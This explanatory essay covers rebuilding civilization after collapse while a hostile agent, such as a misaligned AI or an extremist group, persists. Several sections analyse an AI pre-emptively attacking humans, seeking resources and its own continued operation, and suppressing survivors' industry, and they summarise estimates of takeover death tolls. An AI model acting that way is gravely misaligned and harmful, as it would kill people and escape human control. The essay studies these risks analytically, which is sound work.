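# Recovery from civilizational collapse while a hostile agent persists

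## What do plans for recovery after a collapse contain, and what do they assume?

Recovery planning is the study of how people could rebuild after a disaster large enough to end the present way of life. The field is small and overlaps with research on global catastrophic risk, agriculture, engineering and archival work. People in the field have written books on basic technology, stored seeds and data in vaults, designed simple machines, and looked for foods that don't depend on a normal harvest. Most of them plan for a disaster that strikes and then stops. Recovery would be harder if whatever caused the collapse were still active and could attack what the survivors rebuild. Hardly anyone has written about that case directly, and the nearest evidence comes from war, sanctions and communities that hid from a stronger power.

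Collapse means a large, lasting loss of the institutions, trade and technology that support today's societies, with some people surviving. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, and they point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically cause it, since people live in many places and some can adapt. Recovery means regaining enough population, industry and self-government for a lasting and open future, which need not copy the old world. By this definition, a population of farmers that survives for thousands of years but can never again make steel has not recovered.

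A refuge is a place that people supply and staff in advance so that a group can live through a global catastrophe. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. It could be dangerous without being conscious or hating people. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that more resources, continued operation and freedom of action can be useful for many tasks, so a system might seek them at people's expense. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must behave this way. The opponent is the hostile agent that remains active after the collapse and can act against survivors. It could be a machine, such as a misaligned AI, or human, such as an organised group.

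### Archives, seeds, kits and emergency food

A knowledge archive is a store of technical and scientific information for people to read after a collapse. *The Knowledge* (Penguin, April 2014), by Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist at the University of Westminster, is an attempt to fit one into a single book. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, Dartnell argued that existing libraries would help survivors less than one might hope, because their books describe how industry works now and omit the steps needed to build it from nothing. He wanted a sequence of techniques, each within reach of people who had mastered the previous one. Much of his material came from the appropriate-technology movement, which designs tools that a village can build and repair. He downloaded about 10 gigabytes of its documents and found about 80% useless and perhaps 5% superb.

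Dartnell admits that the book has gaps. It covers mathematics in only one footnote. He also drafted a ten-step guide to founding a democracy but threw it away, reasoning that whoever had the biggest gun would make those decisions.

The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, began a larger collection in 2014, called the Manual for Civilization. Its *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?* describes a library of 3,500 books, chosen with the help of members and displayed at The Interval, the foundation's public space in the city. Science Gallery Dublin's *Selections from the Manual for Civilization* lists four categories: how-to books, rigorous science fiction, the cultural canon, and works on long-term thinking. Once the shelves are full, a new book can enter only if members vote another one off. In *Toward a manual for civilization*,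 the foundation says it is not trying to be "apocalyptic or at all predictive" and values the conversation that choosing the books starts. That modesty is sensible, since a collection in one room in a large city would be unlikely to survive a nuclear war.

The Arctic World Archive, a commercial operation, stores data on reels of film in a disused coal mine near Longyearbyen on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago. According to the BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works*, it took more than 100 deposits from over 30 countries in its first eight years, including manuscripts from the Vatican Library and scans of the Taj Mahal. The Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* (2026) reports a further deposit on 28 February 2026 from more than 25 international organisations, including UNESCO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Most of this material is heritage,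 and little of it would help survivors with practical tasks such as smelting iron. The archive also holds open-source software, as its *Deposited data in 2026* mentions, but software is useful only to people who already have computers. Depositors can use a visual format or a digital one similar to QR codes. Early survivors could read only the visual reels, using a lens and a light.

The nearby Svalbard Global Seed Vault opened in 2008 as a backup for the world's gene banks, the institutions that store crop varieties. Schütz (2026), in *First Seed Deposit of 2026 at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, puts the total after February's deposit at 1,386,102 samples. This figure is approximate, because he counts 7,864 new samples in that deposit and the vault itself counts 8,880. About 130 gene banks in almost 90 countries keep copies there, according to the Norwegian government's *18 000 new seed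 samples to Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. The vault preserves many varieties but does not hold enough of any crop to sow a country's fields, so Dartnell suggested to 80,000 Hours a second kind of store, granaries of traditional seed in bulk. Many farms now sow high-yielding hybrids, whose grain farmers cannot usefully replant, so a population that lost its seed factories would soon need traditional seed.

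Rebuilding kits are prepared sets of tools, designs, seeds or parts for restarting basic production. The standard example is the Global Village Construction Set, by Marcin Jakubowski and his group Open Source Ecology. A community that owns some of its machines can use them to build the rest. Dartnell regards the set as the complement to his book because it supplies tools to go with the understanding he offers. He would also like warehouses of generators and simple village-level equipment that someone could open as a catastrophe begins.

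The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people when crops fail, for instance because smoke from a nuclear war blocks sunlight. Its researchers have studied seaweed, which grows fast and tolerates cold, and ways to turn the cellulose in wood into digestible sugar. In a conversation about these foods, Dartnell doubted that survivors would find it easy to make sugar from wood and preferred mushrooms, which already turn dead wood into food. Both sides conceded that the results might be grim to live on.

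### From leftover stocks back to industry

Most planners put these pieces in the same order. People survive the shock, live on what is left from before, return to farming, and then step by step start producing tools, metals, chemicals and power again.

The first needs are food and clean water. In *Why do we eat what we eat?*, Dartnell (2016) recommends disinfecting water with heavily diluted household bleach. If there is no bleach, he suggests leaving the water in a plastic bottle in the sun for a day or two so that ultraviolet light kills the microbes. He then describes a "Grace Period" in which survivors forage among the leftovers, and estimates that an average supermarket could feed one person for 55 years. He divides the food in stock by a person's daily need and does not mention spoilage or competition for the food. The same stock would feed a village of 200 for about 100 days.

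How long survivors can rely on leftover goods depends on what caused the collapse. A pandemic kills people but leaves their goods behind, while a nuclear war destroys both. Some leftovers also decay quickly. Bodanis, reviewing *The Knowledge* for the *Literary Review*, stressed the first few months, before the diesel under petrol stations clogs.

Survivors have to get farms working before the canned food runs out. The staples would be wheat, rice, maize and other cereals, which grow fast but aren't much use without mills. Water wheels and windmills can power the grinding. Survivors then have to preserve the food by drying, salting or pickling it, or by boiling fruit with plenty of sugar. Popular Science's *Surviving global catastrophe is a matter of community, not commerce* reports research in which urban gardening supplied about 20 percent of the food for a mid-sized city, so most of the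 food has to come from fields outside. Countryfile's *What foods to grow after the apocalypse* names peas as the best urban crop if the climate stays normal, and suggests growing rapeseed to make biodiesel for tractors.

The next step is to rebuild industry by using simple tools to make better ones until complex production is possible again. Raw metal would be easy to find. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that the steel in a fallen skyscraper would still be there after 1,000 years, and that even badly corroded metal would serve as rich ore. Knowledge allows some shortcuts. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from beach sand, seashells and soda ash, and glass can be ground into lenses for a microscope. The Romans could have built one and seen the germs that cause disease if someone had told them how.

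Heat is harder to supply, because smelting, glassmaking, concrete and artificial fertiliser all need a great deal of it, and most of it comes from fossil fuels today. Little easily reached oil remains, though plenty of coal still lies near the surface in some countries. Survivors without coal could burn charcoal, as part of Brazil's steel industry does. Forests would spread over abandoned farmland within a decade or two and provide the wood, until a growing population needed the land again. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes Dartnell's verdict on industrialising without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

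For electricity, he would first use a medieval-style windmill to turn a generator made of copper wire and magnets, or mirrors that focus sunlight to boil water for a steam turbine. Solar panels would come much later, because purifying the silicon takes an industry that already has ample power.

Nobody has tried the whole sequence, and small trials suggest that even parts of it are hard. In the introduction to *The Knowledge*, Dartnell describes how Thomas Thwaites, a London design student, set out in 2008 to make a toaster from raw materials that he dug up himself. He smelted the iron in a metal dustbin with barbecue coals and used a leaf blower as bellows, so he still relied on a product of the industry he was trying to do without. The Future Fund, a philanthropic body, once offered to pay for "civilizational recovery drills" in which people would rebuild key technologies with only the tools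 and knowledge that survivors would have. Dartnell thought no drill could imitate the scale of a real recovery, which would involve thousands of people and take years at the least, possibly generations.

### Three layers of defence, and the threat that looks for survivors

Recovery plans belong to resilience, the last of three lines of defence that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg distinguish in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Resilience depends largely on people living scattered over the whole planet, some of them cut off from others for months at a time or with years of food in store. The paper classifies every threat separately for each line of defence, by how it starts, how it grows and how it kills the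 survivors, and the last classification has five classes.

| Class | How it could end humanity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people are or could be | A deadly gamma-ray burst striking the entire planet |
| Vector | People carry it with them | A lethal pandemic with a long incubation period |
| Agency | Someone deliberately tries to reach everybody | An AI agent that kills humans to pre-empt interference |
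| Habitat | It ruins the environment that people need | An asteroid impact that stops crops from growing for years |
| Capability | It removes an ability that society needs in the long run | A war after which civilisation never recovers, so that a later disaster kills the rest |

A threat's origin does not determine its class. Terrorists who release an engineered virus act with malice, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still count the result as a vector risk, because the virus spreads without further help from them. A submarine crew may escape it simply by being out of contact. In an agency risk, the actor keeps acting after the first attack. Unlike a virus, it can learn about survival plans beforehand, for example from a refuge's building permit, and prepare for them. It can also watch what survivors do and adjust.

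Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say only that a deliberate actor "may" find it easier to get through the resilience layer. They argue from the nature of such an actor and offer no historical cases. However, an omnicidal opponent, one that aims to kill every human being, has to succeed everywhere, including against submarine crews and isolated peoples, and intelligence alone does not give it the means to reach them all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down could help against both vector and agency risks. Their example is the philosopher Karim Jebari's proposal for permanently staffed, self-sufficient underground refuges, although they note Nick Beckstead's argument that such shelters would add little to existing protection.

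The classes don't fully cover an agent that lets people live but wrecks every foundry they build. Such an agent would cause a capability risk on purpose, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss deliberate actors only where the actor is trying to reach everybody. The difference matters for recovery because wrecking foundries is much easier than reaching everybody. The agent can ignore scattered farmers and concentrate on the few places where industry restarts.

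### Five assumptions that an active opponent breaks

Planners usually assume that the danger has passed by the time rebuilding begins. In the introduction to *The Knowledge*, Dartnell describes the world ending through a flu pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid. In one version of the pandemic, terrorists released the virus, but they play no further part in the scenario. He expects armed scavengers for a while, but believes that "morality and rationality would ultimately prevail" and that settlement would follow. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) comes closer to describing a lasting danger. It simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Each year, a society adds a fixed amount *r* to its technology *T* and faces a fixed chance *h* of a shock that brings it down. The highest *h* used is 0.005, or one shock in 200 years on average. The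 paper lists AI misalignment among the sources of *h*, yet *h* stays the same whatever the society builds. If the society faced an opponent, *h* would depend on *T* and could rise sharply as soon as the society lit its first furnace.

That dependence requires someone to notice the furnace, and recovery plans leave observers out. Charcoal burning, smelting, large windmills and forest clearance produce signatures, meaning traces such as light, heat, smoke or radio that an observer can detect from a distance. The work of Blanco and colleagues, who are partly interested in how long a civilisation remains visible to distant astronomers, clearly shows this omission. They treat a society as detectable whenever it is active, but unharmed by detection.

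Planners even treat publicity as a merit. Dartnell suggested to 80,000 Hours that "big conspicuous markers" might guide survivors to their nearest archive. The Long Now Foundation looked forward to shelves that people could see from outside the building. Gizmodo's *Norway Gets a New Doomsday Vault That Stores Data* gives the Arctic archive's location down to the mine number and adds that the seed vault is nearby. This openness makes sense because an archive that nobody can find is worthless, and donors like to see what they paid for. But an opponent who could read the news before the collapse could also find the archives, and then destroy them or wait there for survivors.

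Many planners also assume that time favors the survivors. They worry about early losses, such as diesel going stale and livestock being eaten, but after that they see little danger in a slow recovery, because forests grow back, iron remains in the ruins, and film stored in a cold mine can last for centuries. An opponent can use those years too. Its search capacity, the ability to find and reach survivors, may decay as its machines wear out or its members die, in which case waiting helps the survivors, or it may grow faster than anything they can build.

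Finally, the plans assume that a failed attempt can be repeated. In the simulations of Blanco and colleagues, a society that collapses keeps a fraction of its technology, lies dormant for a set number of years, regains part of its resources and starts again, as often as the simulated 1,000 years allow. Blanco and colleagues say they chose the values for these steps to be consistent with each scenario and did not take them from observation. Survivors learning ironmaking from a book would also expect to rely on trial and error, because their first furnaces will fail. They can learn from a furnace accident, but a raid may kill the people who know the most about ironmaking, and the opponent then knows which valley to search.

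## Who might try to stop survivors from rebuilding, and why?

What survivors can safely do depends on what the opponent wants. An opponent that wants every human dead has a reason to attack a fishing camp, while one that objects only to factories can leave the camp alone until somebody builds a factory there. The suppression threshold, the level of rebuilding at which the opponent decides to act, varies widely across four possible aims.

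| Aim | What would trigger an attack | What survivors could do without provoking one |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Finding people, whatever they are doing | Nothing that reveals where they are |
| Preventing industry | A furnace, a power plant, a technical school or an archive | Farm, keep animals and practise whatever crafts the opponent accepts |
| Preventing rivals | Anything that could challenge the opponent, such as an army or a competing AI | Farm, trade and perhaps make metal on a small scale |
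| Something else, with harm as a side effect | Being in the way of land or materials that the opponent wants | Almost anything, in places that the opponent has no use for yet |

An opponent that wants no rivals might ignore ploughs, wells and even a small ironworks, and attack only when people make weapons or join their villages into a state. If the opponent harms people only as a side effect, limiting what they rebuild gains them very little. It may strip a valley for ore whether or not the people living there have a steelworks.

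Opponents can also combine these aims or move from one to another. An AI expanding for its own purposes could ignore a village for decades, then attack it for interfering with a mine. Survivors would have to infer how much interference the AI tolerates from which settlements it attacks, and the first attack may leave nobody alive to warn the others.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts agents who would destroy the world by four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Extinction and the destruction of civilisation correspond to the first two rows of the table. The other two goals can start a collapse, but an agent who wanted only those might be satisfied before anyone starts to rebuild. Torres's list omits agents who only want to have no rivals, although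 that motive has driven many ordinary wars.

### Why an AI might strike first

A misaligned AI could seek resources and try to keep itself running at people's expense without hating them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the pattern instrumental convergence.

An AI with a long-term goal will fail if someone shuts it down, wrecks its machines or builds a second AI with a different goal. People might do any of these things, and the AI can remove the danger more easily while they are weak, so it has a reason to attack pre-emptively. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) quotes a short version of this argument: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The AI has a reason to prevent rivals if people are threats, but if they are only resources,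 or live on top of some, it harms them as a side effect.

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) considers an AI more likely to be indifferent to humans than malicious, but does not rule out malice. Programmers could give an AI hostile aims deliberately or through a philosophical or technical mistake. Such an AI could aim to kill everyone, in which case staying poor would not protect survivors.

An AI that attacks to pre-empt threats has much less reason to attack farmers in a remote valley, who can't shut it down or build a competitor. Some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, doubted that an AI could kill nearly everyone, because large populations already live in remote and harsh places. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI risk website AISafety.info, suggests that an AI might not bother to hunt these people down, since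 they would pose no threat, "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization." That condition is a suppression threshold, and it matters more for recovery than the reassurance, because people the AI ignores are safe only until they start rebuilding.

Nobody has good evidence about how much rebuilding an AI would tolerate before intervening. A smithy poses no danger to a data centre, but an AI that plans decades ahead may care about what the smith's grandchildren could build. It could also let survivors rebuild while it watched them, if it were confident of noticing the dangerous steps in time.

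AISafety.info argues that being ignored would not save these people for long. A superintelligence in uncontested control could double its industry much faster than any human economy has. It might cover the Earth's surface with data centres and factories and scorch it with waste heat, capture all of the sun's energy, or take planets apart for raw materials. Remote farmers would die because the planet could no longer support them, even if they never tried to rebuild industry.

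This reply depends on the AI winning completely and caring only about something alien to people. AISafety.info lists several ways people could survive a superintelligence, including one in which it tries to take control but someone stops it partway through. Much of recovery planning would concern that case, because if an AI is remaking the whole planet, there will soon be no survivors to plan for. If the attempt caused a collapse and left the AI damaged or confined to part of the world, survivors may have years or generations in which the suppression threshold matters.

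### How many people would a takeover kill?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He expects about half of the people now alive to die, and he sees about a 25% chance that the takeover would lead to human extinction within 300 years. He calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, so these figures are one informed person's guesses.

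Greenblatt considers three ways AIs might cause human deaths. They might kill people to gain or keep power, including in attempts that fail. Their industry might make the planet unlivable, for instance by boiling the oceans. They might also want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that the change amounts to death.

Industry contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate of extinction risk. He thinks that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare people would eventually kill everyone through its industry. But an AI that cared even slightly about people might spare them, because keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

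Greenblatt puts the chance of such slight care at perhaps 85%. The AI might care somewhat about people, or other powerful beings, such as aliens it meets later, might reward it for keeping people alive. He gives about a 20% chance that slight care would not be enough, because the AI could be impatient, could be in an industrial race with other AIs, or might never act on something that matters so little to it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that slight care exists and suffices. He raises the odds of survival a little because some AIs might care a lot and others might not want rapid growth. His final estimate is a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion.

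Where industry has not already caused extinction, he estimates that killing for the sake of power adds a 5% chance of it, and he expects such killing to kill about a quarter of all people. An active wish to kill adds about 4% to the chance of extinction. Overall, he estimates that about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction and the rest kill around 35% of people, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone.

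Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected to both of Greenblatt's reasons for hope. He expects any weak preference an AI has about humans to be distorted, so that the AI could satisfy it better with something other than the people who exist. He also thinks the story that an AI would preserve people to sell them to aliens is too specific, and that most versions of it would include a step most people would call death. Another critic, replying to the Redwood Research essay, could not go above 10–15% for the chance that an AI would care even a little. Most of the dispute depends on this estimate, because using it in place of Greenblatt's 85% would make extinction the likely result under his own reasoning.

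The dispute matters more for survival than for recovery. Greenblatt accepts that people would lose control of their future even if they lived, and Soares describes the best case as something like life in a zoo. In his estimates, Greenblatt counts people as alive even if an AI keeps them in a shelter while its machines destroy the biosphere. Those people couldn't rebuild anything, so his 75% chance of avoiding extinction can't be taken as the chance of recovery.

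### Does a weaker AI have more reason to attack?

Greenblatt's estimates apply to AIs that hold effectively all power. He adds that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would otherwise be less sure of winning. An AI that had won only partial control might also exterminate most people to improve its chances of keeping that control. This might make an AI with incomplete power the opponent most determined to stop survivors from rebuilding.

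An AI has reason to attack survivors when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that they will one day overthrow it if left alone, *L* is how much it would lose if they did, and *C* is how much it would lose by making an attack that removes the danger, including any risk the attack creates. When an AI controls everything, *p* is close to zero, so it has little to gain from burning down a workshop. But *C* is also close to zero, because it has machines to spare. A weaker AI has more to fear from the workshop but would also lose more by attacking it, so its weakness strengthens the motive without always making an attack more likely.

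Greenblatt argues that killing large numbers of people early in an AI takeover could backfire by provoking a stronger reaction, when the AI could otherwise have kept gaining power quietly. Sparing people may also help the AI keep human allies for a time. After a collapse, it would have less reason to fear a reaction, because few governments or armies would remain. Allies could become more valuable, though, if the AI still needed people to repair its machines or run its power stations. In that case, it would have a reason to let some industry return under its own control.

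The threshold also depends on which threats concern the AI most. If it is mainly concerned about a competing AI, it can tolerate a great deal of rebuilding, because survivors would need advanced electronics before they could build one. But people with explosives and a few radios could sabotage a power line long before they could make a computer chip, and an AI with only one or two power stations would have to take that threat seriously.

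A weak AI usually has few sensors too, so it can't easily tell a foundry that casts ploughshares from one that casts gun barrels, and it might attack both to be safe. But if it can carry out only a few raids a year, it has to reserve them for the targets it considers most threatening, and small workshops may escape. Survivors can't predict which it will do from its weakness alone.

The inference therefore holds for motive but only partly for behaviour. The worst case for people trying to rebuild may be an AI of middling strength, which can destroy any settlement it finds but is weak enough that a settlement could grow into a threat to it. No one has observed such an AI, so this claim rests only on reasoning about incentives.

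### Human groups that want mass death

Human opponents are easier to study because some have published their aims and a few have acted on them. In *Agential Risks*, Torres lists five types of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres also distinguishes extinction risks from stagnation risks, in which people survive but live in severe and permanent deprivation, perhaps like their Palaeolithic ancestors. A permanent failure to recover would be a stagnation risk.

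Who might be an opponent depends on whether the goal is extinction or stagnation. Someone who wants extinction must want everyone else to die and accept dying too. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. Torres found groups that had pursued mass suicide and groups whose beliefs came close to omnicide, but no notable group that combined the two. Someone who wants stagnation need not want anyone to die. Torres's example of this mindset is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grievance over zoning. In 2004 he spent more than two hours wrecking buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer, and he was the only person who died.

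The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came much closer to mass killing. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The cult turned to violence after failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, and it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack injured thousands and killed thirteen people according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, or twelve according to Torres.

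Torres reports that Aum's members believed people "with great karma" and those under the cult's protection would live through the coming world war. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a similar hope in RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Groups like these would plan to be among the survivors. They might not object to farms or workshops of their own, while treating everyone else's as the remains of a world that was supposed to end. Giving up industry would not satisfy them, although some other survivors might be able to join them.

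These groups have achieved very little of what they wanted. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists' ambitions to harm all of humanity have vastly exceeded their abilities, and that such harm is extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. They expect a few individuals in any population of eight billion to want to cause it, but think a group would have a better chance of success. Most members of a group have to share the motive, and few ideologies provide one.

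A collapse might produce more opponents of rebuilding. Torres cites the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who finds that people are more likely to see a crisis in cosmic terms when it threatens their basic identity and dignity, when losing that identity is unthinkable, and when ordinary human effort can't solve the problem. Many survivors would meet all three conditions. New opponents could therefore emerge among people who had shown no interest in violence before the collapse, and no list of today's extremists would include them.

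States, or what remains of them, are more likely to try to prevent rivals from emerging. Torres treats rogue states as a stagnation risk because they use violence mostly to defend or extend their territory, which requires people to be alive. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a response to Torres, argues that superpowers should be included too. After a collapse, a surviving garrison with fuel and working vehicles might want foundries, but only if it owned them. It might attack survivors who built one independently and help those who accepted its rule.

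### Groups that oppose reconstruction itself

Some people object to industry even if nobody uses it against them. Most environmental movements are peaceful, as Torres stresses, and even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members think the planet would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion. The clearest exception is Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician known as the Unabomber. He had carried out 16 bombings and murdered three people by the time The Washington Post (1995) printed his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*.

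Kaczynski's essay mostly attacks society as it was in 1995, but paragraphs 165 and 166 discuss what happens after a breakdown. He warns that industrial society might start to rebuild itself within the first few years, because many people would be anxious to get the factories running again. He wants his followers to spread an ideology beforehand so that, when the breakdown comes, people will smash what remains of the system beyond repair. His targets include both restarted industry and the knowledge archive: "The factories should be destroyed, technical books burned, etc."

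He also thought that revolutionaries could bring down the industrial system only if it was already in serious trouble for other reasons. A collapse they did not cause would give people who share his views the opportunity he describes. He expected a sudden breakdown to kill many people, since the population could not feed itself without advanced technology. But their deaths were not his aim, and a follower of the essay would have no reason to attack survivors who lived simply.

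It is unclear how simply Kaczynski wanted people to live. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), a philosophical critique that rejects his theory as a whole, describes his goal as a return to pre-industrial ways of living, which would allow ploughs, water mills and village smiths. Torres gives his slogan as "Back to the Pleistocene", an age before farming. Survivors who built a water mill would therefore be in danger only from those of his followers who wanted to go back that far.

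Deep Green Resistance, a radical environmental group based in the United States, sought to dismantle industrial civilisation, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Third Decade and Beyond*. The same source reports that members of Earth First!, an older radical movement, had mixed responses to the group. In a mission statement reprinted by MasterResource, a blog hostile to the group, Deep Green Resistance declares that "Industrial civilization can be stopped." It describes itself as an aboveground organisation that uses direct action, but its advocates also champion underground resistance and regard sabotage and violence as necessary, according to the article *Decisive Ecological Warfare*.

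The mission statement is about existing industry, whereas Kaczynski wrote explicitly about preventing its return. Still, anyone who believes that industrial civilisation is destroying life on Earth has a reason to oppose rebuilding it. Some supporters might feel less urgency if a collapse had already cut pollution and let forests grow back, while others might see the first new coal mine as proof that their work was unfinished.

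Kaczynski's bombs had no noticeable effect on industrial output, and a group of his followers would probably do no better against today's economy. A small recovering settlement would be far more vulnerable. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "existential spoiler" for an attack that sabotages efforts to reduce an existential risk. Such an attack may need modest abilities, but it does lasting harm only if people can't redo the work or replace what was destroyed in time. Today the owners of a burned factory can order new machines, and a library can buy another copy of a lost book, but survivors with one foundry and one manual may be unable to replace either.

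## Could the opponent outlast the collapse, and how would survivors know?

An opponent can stop people from rebuilding only while it can still act, and a collapse cuts off its supplies along with everyone else's. An AI relies on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run today, while a human group relies on food, ammunition and new members. If the opponent can no longer act after ten years, survivors who can stay out of its way for that long have avoided most of the danger, but they also need a way to find out that it has gone.

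### What an AI needs to keep running

An AI runs on computers, which need a steady supply of electricity. They turn almost all of it into heat, which fans or pumps have to carry away. Chips, drives and pumps break, so the AI also needs spare parts, and robots or people to install them. To find and attack survivors, it needs sensors, vehicles or weapons, and communications that link them to its computers.

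The opponent's electricity would probably fail first. Coal and gas power plants stop when fuel deliveries stop. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more but needs a trained crew. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel, so an AI with its own dam or solar field could keep running much longer, until a bearing or a piece of control equipment wore out. Good figures on how long power plants run without any staff are scarce, because owners don't abandon working plants.

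Satellites also depend on commands that people send from the ground. Those in low orbits gradually fall unless they fire their thrusters, and navigation satellites lose accuracy without regular corrections. An AI could send these commands itself as long as it had a working antenna with power. Once its links failed, it might still run in one building but have no information about a valley 500 kilometres away. Its ability to search could therefore decline long before it stopped working.

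Much of the daily work in a data centre is clearing faults that do no permanent damage. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues tracked 1,168 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, for 855 days on a research computer in Illinois (*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, 2025). The average machine was available 99.5% of the time, but some faults stopped a chip until someone reset it or restarted the machine. One such recovery took 23 hours, and a memory error lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

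An AI could presumably order most of these restarts itself if a copy on another machine noticed the fault. Errors that give wrong results without stopping anything are harder to catch. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes 37 interruptions of this type. Staff traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

### How fast would its chips fail?

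Published estimates of how long AI chips last differ widely. Shilov reports one to three years in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, citing an unnamed Google architect. According to SpaceDaily, critics of the industry's accounting expect two or three years, while Nvidia, the main manufacturer, defends four to six.

Some of these figures describe when a chip stops making money, which can happen long before it breaks. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work per watt, so a company with limited power may replace an old chip that still works. An AI with no competitors and no supplier would keep the old one. Goedecke, a blogger who has collected evidence for longer lives, cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old chips in full use. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had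 never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs that ran for a year. It had 58 incidents, 50 of which needed only some kind of restart. Eight parts broke (one GPU, five processors and two network cards), which the paper converts to a failure rate of about 6.25% a year. A robot or technician could replace parts like these with working ones from machines that had already failed.

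On Titan, an American supercomputer, 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs (about 22%) had at least one serious failure in nearly seven years of records, according to data in *SSH-Net* (2026). Roughly three-quarters of these failures were memory errors, which don't necessarily ruin a chip. GPUs at the top of the cabinets failed sooner than those at the bottom, and earlier research on Titan had linked reliability to heat. An AI with failing cooling would probably lose chips faster.

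The 9% annual failure rate that SpaceDaily attributes to Meta may overstate how many chips fail permanently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large model on about 16,000 GPUs, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. If each of those had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 10% a year, but many chips go back to work after an interruption. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw much higher hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

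Suppose an AI has 100,000 working chips at the collapse and can neither repair nor replace any of them. If a fraction *f* of the remaining chips fails in each period, the number left after *t* periods is 100,000 × (1 − *f*)^*t*.

| Share of chips lost | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% a year | 72,400 | 52,400 | 14,400 |
| 9% a year | 62,400 | 38,900 | 5,900 |
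| 2% a month | 29,800 | 8,900 | About 70 |
| 5% a month | 4,600 | About 200 | None |

The monthly rows probably overstate the AI's losses because they count every hardware failure as the permanent loss of a chip. The yearly rows probably understate losses over 30 years, since old equipment tends to fail more often. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) cites a Google study in which the annual failure rate of hard drives rose from 1.7% in the first year to more than 8.6% in the third. If the AI's annual loss rate began at 6.25% and rose by one percentage point each year, fewer than 100 chips would remain after 30 years instead of 14,400.

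Even 100 chips might be enough for some purposes. *DumpsterCluster* shows that used GPUs costing $60 each can run a language model with 70 billion parameters, although a model of that size is far from the strongest today. An AI could also switch most of its chips off and keep them as spares, or run them more gently, which Shilov's architect recommends to prolong their lives. The table therefore suggests that a stock of chips could last for decades if the power and cooling did, so survivors can't count on the hardware dying within a few years.

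### What RAND thought an AI would need to finish the job

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, who set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

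The team studied three scenarios. It found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people live too far apart and the bombs could not irradiate all the world's farmland. Engineered diseases were more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone it reached. The team could not show that this was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out either.

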